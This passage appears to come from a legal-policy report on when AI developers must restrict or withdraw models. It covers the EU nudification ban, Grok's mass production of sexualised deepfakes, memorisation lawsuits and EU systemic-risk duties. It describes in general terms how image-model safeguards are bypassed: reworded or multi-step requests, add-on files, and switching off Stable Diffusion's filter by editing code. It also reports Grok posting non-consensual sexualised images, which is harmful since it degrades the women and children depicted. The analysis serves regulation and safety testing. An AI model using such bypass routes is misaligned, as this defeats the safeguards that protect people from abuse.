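chance of at least one nude image. I would be surprised if a regulator called that irreproducible. A single strange picture that nobody can obtain again is probably not enough. At no point does anyone have to find the weights responsible, list the other prompts that would work or name a victim, so aggregate knowledge is enough to meet this part of the test.

Compliance then depends on the safeguards. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The article itself uses the stricter phrase "reliably prevent", and neither wording sets a numerical threshold.

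Suppose a model receives 2,000 requests a day for a forbidden image. The prompt filter misses 5% of them, and a classifier that checks the finished pictures misses 2% of the forbidden images it sees. If their errors are independent, one request in 1,000 succeeds, or about two a day. A user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one image, so the company should limit repeated attempts and close accounts as well as improve its filters. The actual success rate may be higher, because a request that is hard for one filter to judge may also be hard for the other.

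The duty to correct misuse continues after launch. If the company only blocks the name of a woman who complains, the same method still works against everyone else, so it also needs to find out how the request got through and block that method.

I wouldn't count on an exemption for systems already on the EU market before December 2026, although a provider might claim one because "placing on the market" means first supply there. The AI Act's grace period for older high-risk systems does not cover prohibited practices, and a duty to correct reported misuse makes little sense unless it applies to systems already in use. Even if older systems were exempt, a major new version might count as a new system.

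### Jailbreaks and open-weight models

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. They are meant to explain how the ban applies, alongside the Commission's existing guidelines on forbidden practices. Even final guidelines do not bind the courts, so the recitals remain the firmer guide to safeguards, jailbreaks and open-weight models.

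According to the recitals, a provider has to consider foreseeable ways around its safeguards that need no significant technical modification. These clearly include rewording a request and asking for the picture in several steps that each look innocent. Retraining the model on a private collection of images is probably a significant modification, so a provider whose safeguards fail only against that has a good defence.

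The hard cases lie between these. For example, enthusiasts share small add-on files that change what an image model can draw, and a user can load one in a few clicks. The file alters the model, which suggests a technical modification, but someone else did all the technical work. The provider has to anticipate popular add-ons if the test is ease of use, but not if the test is whether the weights have changed. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the ban, though the second is easier to apply.

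Open-weight models make this question urgent. The original code for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, included a filter for sexual images that users could switch off by editing the code. A court could well decide that deleting a few lines is not a significant modification. The provider would then have to rely on safeguards in the weights, which in practice means filtering the training data or removing concepts from the model before release.

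After release, the European Union expects corrective measures only if they are reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy". A provider that cannot retrieve downloaded copies doesn't have to do so, but it can publish a safer version and take down the old one. This exception applies only to correction. A provider that releases a model without safeguards cannot excuse their absence by saying that it had no control over the model after release.

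### What happened with Grok

The events that led to the ban began in late December 2025, when the chatbot Grok gained an image-editing tool on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same corporate group as X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that users made and shared directly on X. Typically, a user replied to a woman's photograph by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly.

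The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, so the total is not a count of illegal images. It still indicates how quickly abuse can spread when people can generate and share images in the same place.

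Authorities in several countries responded during January:

| Date in January 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to report on its response, and demanded a review of Grok's technical safeguards |
| 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Temporarily blocked access to Grok |
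| 12 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 16 | California's attorney general | Told xAI to stop creating and distributing the illegal images |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act |

X restricted the tool in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, though non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app and website. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool on X but did not stop subscribers from doing so. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Journalists soon reported that the separate app could still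 produce such images.

None of these measures publicly required xAI to retrain, edit or delete the model. India came closest, because it wanted a review of how Grok handled prompts and generated images. Indonesia and Malaysia went furthest in practice by blocking the whole service, including every lawful use, but the blocks affected only access to Grok, and both countries later restored it. In the terms used for other models, X first restricted the tool and then constrained it.

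In February, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated imagery. Biometric Update's *europe formalizes concerns about genai enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that the authorities reminded organisations that the law applies to developing these systems as well as using them. That could support a demand for changes to a model, though the authorities ordered none in the statement.

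The EU's lawmakers then added the ban to a package of amendments already under negotiation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, put a ban in its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament did the same.

The ban would probably miss many of the pictures that prompted it, because the recitals exclude realistic images of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity. A bikini picture made of a woman against her will is degrading and may break other laws, but it will often fall outside point (ba). A provider that blocks only what Article 5 covers could therefore face the same public anger as X did, and an investigation under a different law.

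### Objections to the ban

AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, supported the ban during negotiations. In the organisation's April policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wanted lawmakers to spare legitimate uses and take care over liability. The final text addresses much of the first concern. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish images, nude pictures of unidentifiable people, or medical applications to which the patient consents. A person who uses a general image model for lawful work doesn't break the ban even if its provider failed to install proper safeguards.

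The concern about liability is harder to dismiss, because a company can't tell in advance whether its filters are "reasonable", "adequate" and reliable enough, and the state of the art they must match will keep changing. A fixed error rate would be more predictable, but companies could easily game it by choosing convenient test requests, and it would soon be out of date. The flexible standard seems less bad, provided regulators explain their decisions in enough detail for other companies to learn from them.

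AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* also argues that the Commission must punish platforms faster, with substantial fines, and that lawmakers should examine whether victims are entitled to compensation. The ban meets these demands only partially at best. It covers the production of images, whereas the Digital Services Act applies only when somebody shares them on a platform, as Seck and Maier point out. Victims keep whatever remedies national law already gives them.

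European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects to the amending law more broadly. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others, calls the law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". The law does postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The reply is that the ban is itself a new protection, which took effect within months. These points can both be true, since the ban helps women whose photographs have been digitally undressed by strangers, even though job applicants rejected by an algorithm must wait longer for the safeguards they were promised.

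The ban's effect will depend on enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles cases in which the same company or group made both the model and the system built on it. It also handles systems that are part of the largest online platforms, so a case like Grok's would go there. National authorities handle most other cases. The Commission can fine a provider up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small firms. The maximum would therefore be €140 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €280,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €4 million.

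The regulators can also make a provider withdraw or recall a system. For the company in the example, this may be a stronger incentive than the fine, since its image model earns nothing while it is off the market.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Grok's restrictions left open whether a model's training can itself be a reason to take the model down. That question had come up in December 2023, when David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published an investigation of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train several image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5.

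Thiel could not lawfully seek out and view the images, so he compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material and then looked for similar entries. Child protection organisations with legal authority checked the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them. These are minimum figures, because fingerprinting finds only images already identified and many of the links no longer worked.

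A thousand images among five billion is about one in five million. Thiel thought the images had probably influenced the models to some extent, but that a model that had learned about children and about adult sexual activity could combine the two without having seen any abuse. He still recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 wherever feasible, unless someone had added safety measures, and that developers avoid training one model on both erotic material and pictures of children.

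The second recommendation matters more for future models. Filters that catch only illegal files don't stop a model from combining lawful material, so the developer has to remove one of the lawful categories. For most commercial products, adult sexual content is easier to give up.

LAION, the German non-profit organisation behind the dataset, took it offline that month and released a new version in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. The same month, the company Runway took its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 down from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Runway said it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, as planned, and did not present the removal as a response to Thiel's findings. Other people who had copies uploaded them again.

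No authority ordered Runway to remove the model, so the case is weak evidence that tainted training data creates a legal duty to withdraw. It is better evidence of how late a withdrawal can come. The recommendation came 14 months after the model's release in October 2022, and Runway removed it eight months later. By then, users had downloaded the weights in huge numbers and built many other models from them.

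### When testing would be a crime

A developer that suspects its model can write ransomware can test this by asking the model for some in a sealed laboratory. It usually can't test for child sexual abuse material this way, because making such images is a serious crime in many countries, whatever the reason. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, drew attention to this problem in work published in 2025. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and it has no general exemption for companies that make them to test their own models.

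An employee whose test proves that the model has the capability could therefore be convicted of a crime. One verified demonstration is usually enough to establish that a model has a capability, but that rule is of little help when the law forbids anyone to carry out the demonstration.

Developers have to infer the capability from things they can lawfully examine. They can search the training data for known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints. They can check separately whether the model draws realistic children in ordinary scenes and whether it draws nude adults. If it does both, they should assume it can combine them. They can also send forbidden requests through the prompt filter with the image generator disconnected and count how many the filter lets through. This measures part of the safeguard without producing anything illegal, but it doesn't test for illegal pictures that an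 innocent prompt might produce.

The inference can be wrong in either direction. A model might keep the two concepts apart better than expected, or a clumsy refusal in the separate tests might hide an ability that users could easily reach. Because a missed capability could lead to abuse of real children whose photographs are online, while a false alarm means some extra filtering and lost lawful images, it seems right to act on a strong inference here rather than wait for a demonstration.

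The EU's ban leaves some room for testing. Its recitals state that the "without right" defence includes the legitimate use of a system in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) to check whether it complies with the ban. But the defence has to exist "under national law", and a recital does not change a country's criminal code. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, refers to "authorised testing" in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), and it is safer to assume that the defence covers only that. A company should get legal advice in every member state where its engineers work before anyone runs a test.

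EU criminal law is also changing. INHOPE reports that the Parliament and Council provisionally agreed in June 2026 to update the 2011 directive with rules on AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce abuse material. The agreement still needs formal adoption, after which member states must write it into their own law.

### The UK's image-generator offence

The UK government took a similar approach to specialised tools in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image-generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It defined the generator as something made or adapted for creating such images.

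This test is narrower than the EU's. A person who retrains a general model on abuse images has adapted it to make such images, and would commit the offence by keeping the file even if he never generated one. The company that released the original model would not commit the offence merely because the model could be adapted. Under the EU test, the same company could break the ban if its own version foreseeably produced such images and lacked proper safeguards. The difference in penalties partly explains why the test is narrower, since it is reasonable to require more before sending someone to prison than before fining a company.

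In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, check models for this capability without committing an offence. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Ministers would set regulations on who could test and under what conditions.

An offence and its defence can take effect on different days, because UK ministers often bring parts of an Act into force separately. A power to authorise testers protects nobody until regulations are in place and the tester meets their conditions. A developer should confirm both before it generates anything. If either is missing, the older law applies, which makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child or a "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that appears to be one. Its defences are narrow and unlikely to cover an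 engineer who is trying to improve a filter.

A company without authorisation can still act on a report from the public. It should preserve the account details and logs as the law allows, pass the material to the police or the national hotline, and block the route the user took. It should not ask its engineers to repeat the request to verify the report.

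## When unlawful content is spread through the weights

The EU ban covers pictures that a model invents. A model can also repeat specific content from its training data, such as a song or a private person's address. If the law forbids holding or copying that content, a court has to decide whether the content is in the model, even though nobody can point to the weights that hold it. Courts and regulators have reached different answers, and the answer affects whether a developer can comply by filtering the outputs alone.

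### Memorisation and the extraction test

Memorisation means a model has learned part of its training data closely enough to reproduce it. If a song's lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, training makes many small adjustments to the weights, which add up until the model can recite the lyrics. The same weights also help the model write everything else, so there is no separate copy to find and delete.

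Researchers test for memorisation without examining the model's weights, by giving it a short prompt, often the opening words of a training document, and comparing the output with the original. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues call a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. For this test, the model always picks the most likely next token. They estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

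Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so the result is a probability. If the prompt is $p$ and the passage consists of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the chance of getting the whole passage in one attempt is

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(s_i \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

A model that gives each correct token of a 100-token verse a 99% probability will recite the verse perfectly 37% of the time. A model that has never seen the verse might give each correct token a 50% probability at best, and it would then succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. One long match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, even if most attempts contain mistakes.

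Short matches prove much less than long ones. A model that guessed birthdays at random would be right for about three people in every thousand, so a single correct birthday could be luck. Testers also have to make sure the words didn't come from a web search or the prompt. Even a perfect result shows only that the model as a whole contains the passage, so an engineer who wants to remove it still doesn't know where in the weights to look.

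### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court's ruling, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), treats as undisputed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were and how the chorus went. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the lyrics in its answers had to come from the model.

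OpenAI accused the lawyers of provoking the answers by trying prompts several times and telling customised versions of the chatbot that they were experts on song lyrics. It also pointed out that nearly all the outputs differed from the originals, and argued that its models store statistical relationships between words, not the texts themselves. GEMA blamed the differences on the random choice of tokens, which OpenAI had built in and could switch off.

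On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA. German copyright law counts a work as copied if it has a physical form from which people can perceive it, directly or with a device. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics, decided that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance, and concluded that the models contained copies. The law firm CMS reports that the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values distributed across many parameters. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific parts stored in the model. GEMA only had to show that the model could reproduce the lyrics recognisably.

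The court prohibited OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its language models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them available in the chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringement and pay damages, though GEMA lost its claim that the garbled versions violated the songwriters' personality rights.

A perfect output filter would satisfy the second prohibition but not the first, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. OpenAI told the court that unlearning a particular text is impossible with current methods. If that is true, OpenAI can comply by licensing the songs or by training a new model without them. It might also comply with the first prohibition by moving the model abroad, since the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. Moving the servers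 wouldn't solve the problem of answers that reach German users.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, objects that the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. It also cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. That estimate is a good argument against calling a model a copy of its entire training data, but it is a weak argument against finding that the model contains nine songs. A 2,000-character song, compressed to roughly one bit per character, needs about 2,000 bits, which fewer than 600 of a large model's billions of parameters could store. The objection to short fragments is stronger, because a few common words could match by chance and might not be original enough for copyright to protect.

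The same chamber of the Munich court applied its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled mostly for GEMA against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. According to the court's announcement, republished by DATEV, GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style for six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The lyrics in the prompt couldn't explain why the resulting music was recognisable, so the court found that two versions of Suno's model contained the works.

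The court also held both companies responsible for the outputs, because they chose the training data and ran the models. That responsibility may shift to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who simply asks for the lyrics. This weakens the argument that the developer only supplies a tool.

Neither ruling is final. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was appealing, arguing that the court had misunderstood how models work. The case is now before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

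### Why Getty lost in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny using Getty's images, but its witnesses gave convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers outside the UK, where UK copyright law doesn't apply. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty therefore dropped its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim that some outputs copied its photographs, saying it did so because Stability had agreed to block the prompts that produced them.

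The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else has made. UK law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and an article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because its training had involved copying. As the law firm William Fry points out, Getty didn't claim that the model itself was a copy of the photographs or that it stored them.

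In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held on 4 November 2025 that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. She accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights during training but found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). She described them as the product of patterns and features learned in training. Adde (2026) emphasises that her finding on storage was based on the evidence.

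The two courts disagreed less about the law than the results suggest. Both asked whether the work was in the model. GEMA proved that the models could reproduce nine particular songs, whereas Getty no longer relied on any photograph that Stable Diffusion could reproduce. The Munich court would have had nothing to compare if it had been given Getty's evidence. UK law also treats storing a work electronically as copying it, so an English judge who saw a model return a known photograph on request might well agree with the judges in Munich.

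Getty might have found such photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. An automated comparison found that these 175 million pictures included near-copies of 94 training images, about one in 3,700 of those most likely to be memorised. The result suggests that the High Court's description was right for nearly all of the training images but wrong for a few, which is a good reason to decide such cases one work at a time.

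The two rulings still differ in law. The Munich court was willing to treat numbers spread across the model as a copy if a machine could reconstruct the work from them. The High Court described weights as learned patterns, which leaves less room for this view because a memorised song is also a learned pattern. An English court would have to decide whether a pattern can be detailed enough to be the work itself.

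The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported the hearing in the Court of Appeal the following year. Until that court rules, a developer should be wary of treating the High Court's decision as permission to import a model regardless of what it has memorised.

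The Court of Justice of the European Union has not settled the question either. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v. Google, concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles allegedly appeared in answers from the chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that Szpunar urged the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The case is mainly about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web, so the ruling may not settle whether memorised text in the weights is a copy. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation.

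Szpunar's view of outputs is more useful to a developer. The Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* reports that he would hold the provider responsible if infringement is built into its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent infringement credibly and effectively. If the court agrees, safeguards will matter a great deal to claims about outputs, but they would not help a developer against a claim that the model itself is a copy.

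### Personal data in the weights

Data protection law raises a similar question about whether a model contains personal data. If it does, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to storing and using the model. If the model is anonymous, the regulation applies only to any personal data in the prompts and answers.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models contain no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relationships between them into numbers, and the authority thought that neither the tokens nor the numbers identified anyone. On this view, people could demand the correction or erasure of what a chatbot wrote about them, but not of anything in the model itself. The authority also concluded that unlawful training would not in itself make later use of the model unlawful.

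The authority recognised that attackers could sometimes extract training data, but doubted that this proved the model stored it, since a plausible sentence about a person might be a coincidence. Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for a correct birthday, but a much less convincing one for an unusual name followed by the correct street, house number and telephone number.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in December 2024. Its Opinion 28/2024 stated that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (EDPB, 2024). For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference, must be "insignificant". So must the likelihood that somebody could obtain such data through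 queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use.

The board gave no number for "insignificant", and a case could depend on whether the risk is measured per request or per day. If one request in 10 million makes the model reveal somebody's address, the risk per request is tiny, but the company in the running example would reveal an address about once a day. A regulator concerned with the people in the training data should look at the daily figure. It should also expect more thorough attacks on an open-weight model.

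If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, national authorities can order corrective measures. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and retraining. The EDPB also lists erasure of the whole model, where erasing only the unlawful part isn't possible and the measure is proportionate. An authority should therefore consider whether retraining would solve the problem before it orders a developer to erase the model.

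A developer can avoid much of this by proving that the finished model is anonymous, though the authority can still punish the unlawful training. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, if the model is anonymous, the training should not affect whether using it is lawful, provided the use involves no personal data.

The board's position on this point is stronger than Hamburg's because the board judges each model on the evidence. Hamburg's view would protect a developer even if its model recited thousands of private addresses on request. But under the board's approach, developers still face the difficulty of showing that a model does not contain something.

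### Destroying models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had companies destroy models without asking whether the models contained anyone's data. Its best-known such order concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition to their photographs only if they turned the feature on, but that the feature was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had also used millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition technology, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts.

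Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It also had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The words "in part" meant that the entire model had to be deleted, so nobody had to find the weights a particular photograph had changed or show that the model could reproduce a face.

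The FTC wanted to deprive Everalbum of what it had gained. If the company had deleted only the photographs, it would have kept the algorithms, the most valuable thing it had made from them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order because it made the company give up the fruits of its deception, and he criticised earlier settlements that had let companies keep such algorithms.

Later settlements followed the same pattern:

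| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its diet app for children collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent | The data, and models or algorithms built with them |
| Ring, 2023 | Staff and contractors could watch customers' private videos, and the company trained algorithms on videos without consent | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and models or algorithms derived from them |
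| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in its shops wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The photographs, and models or algorithms built from them |

These are weak precedents for a general-purpose model. All four companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that resisted. The models also had narrow purposes, and destroying them did the public little harm. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the Ever photographs. A developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would fight much harder, and its lawful users would lose more.

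### Outputs or the whole model

The Munich rulings give the clearest support for accepting proof that a model can reproduce material in place of proof of where the material is stored. A claimant who can make a model recite a song does not have to find the song in the weights, and requiring this would be unfair when even the developer can't do it. The EDPB's test for personal data is much the same. In both areas, repeated extraction is a sound basis for finding that the model contains the material, provided the match is long or unusual enough to rule out chance.

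Extraction proves less about a prohibited capability than about a memorized song. A tester can compare an extracted song with the original, but ransomware that a model has just invented has no original, so it shows only what the model can do and not that the model contains a copy of anything. A court could use the Munich reasoning to decide that the law applies to a capability even if nobody has located it. The court would still need a separate rule that makes the capability unlawful, such as the EU's ban on certain image generators.

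The remedy depends largely on what is unlawful. If only the model's answers are unlawful, the developer can filter them and keep the model. If the model itself is an unlawful copy, filtering isn't enough, and the developer must change the model, get permission or stop using it in countries where it is unlawful. If the developer broke the law to build the model, a regulator may want to take away the whole product, regardless of what the model can now recite.

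Proportionality matters most in the second situation. Suppose the company with 10 million requests a day learns that its model can recite one private person's address. An authority could reasonably accept an immediate filter and a deadline for removing the address from the next version. Destroying the model would deprive millions of people of a useful service to fix a problem that the company can largely contain. The balance would be different if the model could recite two million medical records and the company had no prospect of retraining it. A developer that wants the milder remedy should therefore be able to show that it works. OpenAI's claim that unlearning is impossible may have made it harder to ask for a narrow order.

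Copyright owners can also agree to a licence, which makes the copy lawful without any change to the weights, but no licence is available for images of child abuse. UK law's definition of an indecent photograph of a child includes electronically stored data "capable of conversion into a photograph", and US federal law has a similar definition. Lawmakers had ordinary image files in mind, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that prompting a model counts as conversion. But if a model can regenerate a known abuse image, the weights would probably contain that image under the Munich court's reasoning. The developer would then need urgent legal advice about whether it may keep the weights at all, because filtering the model's answers would not change what the developer possesses.

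## Duties that apply to powerful models in general

A model that can help someone attack a power grid may fall outside every rule described so far, because it need not produce illegal images or contain copyrighted work or personal data. Newer laws in the EU and some US states apply to such a model because it is powerful. They mostly require developers to look for serious risks, reduce them and report accidents, while liability law requires developers to compensate people injured by a dangerous product. Very few of these rules can force a developer to withdraw a model. Perez notes that the UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

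### Systemic risk in EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is a risk of serious, large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that Article 55 applies to a model if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and the Commission can designate other similarly capable models.

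The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't automatically free its developer from these duties.

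These duties apply whether or not the provider knows of a danger. Once a test reveals a dangerous capability, the provider has to reduce the risk even if it cannot locate that capability. But Article 55 doesn't specify how small the risk must become or mention withdrawing the model.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The company with 10 million requests a day therefore needs to check when it first supplied its model in the EU.

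### How a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive proof. According to Arab48, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory first identifies its model's systemic risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For each risk, it defines tiers, measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also explains which safeguards each tier requires and how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

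The company must then add a safety margin. The *Code of Practice* does not specify its size, but the margin must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the testers failed to elicit the model's full capabilities, or that someone will get around the safeguards.

Suppose a company sets a tier that a model reaches when novices using it complete 40% of a set of tasks related to biological weapons. In the company's trial, they complete 31%. Sampling error could be 5 percentage points, and later testers have elicited up to 6 points more than the company's past tests did. The true figure could therefore be as high as 42%, so the company should treat the tier as reached. Adding both errors in full is cautious because it assumes that both made the result too low, and a company could defend a smaller margin if it had good evidence for one.

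A company with aggregate knowledge has already shown that its model has the capability, so most of its uncertainty is about the safeguards. For the company with 10 million requests a day, 100,000 tests without a failure would still be consistent with up to about 300 failures a day, and because of the margin it has to ask whether that many would be acceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the *Code of Practice* commits the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", to add safeguards, and to repeat the assessment. A signatory may supply a model only if it has found the risk acceptable. Read strictly, this means that a company that needs three months to build a better classifier must bring the risk down to an acceptable level in the meantime, perhaps by turning off a feature. If no such step is enough, it must stop supplying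 the model.

Before release, each signatory must also give the AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. A confirmed finding that the model can do something ruled out in the report is clearly such a ground, even if nobody outside the laboratory has obtained a harmful answer.

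This duty arises much earlier than the duty to report serious incidents, which applies only after something has gone wrong. A company that waits for an incident before telling the AI Office about a dangerous capability is therefore too late. The time limits for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms.

The weak point is that each company writes its own criteria and applies them to its own model. Perez stresses that the signatory decides what is acceptable. A company could set its tiers so high that none of its models ever reached them.

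The AI Office receives the criteria and the report. Signatories must also give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories can usually delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days, so the findings may become public whether or not the company acts on them.

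### The Commission's power over a model

If the AI Office isn't satisfied with a provider's answers, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with the basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

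Under the article, the Commission must evaluate a model before asking the provider to reduce its risk, but not before asking for its withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. For withdrawal, the Commission only has to consider the request "necessary and appropriate". In practice, a provider could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and the Commission would struggle to defend taking a widely used model off the market without having examined it. The Commission would not, however, have to identify the responsible weights, the dangerous requests or a victim.

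Before making a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, but it doesn't have to. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A developer with a credible plan therefore has good reason to present it during the dialogue, since promising, say, better classifiers and limits on new accounts may be enough to keep the model available.

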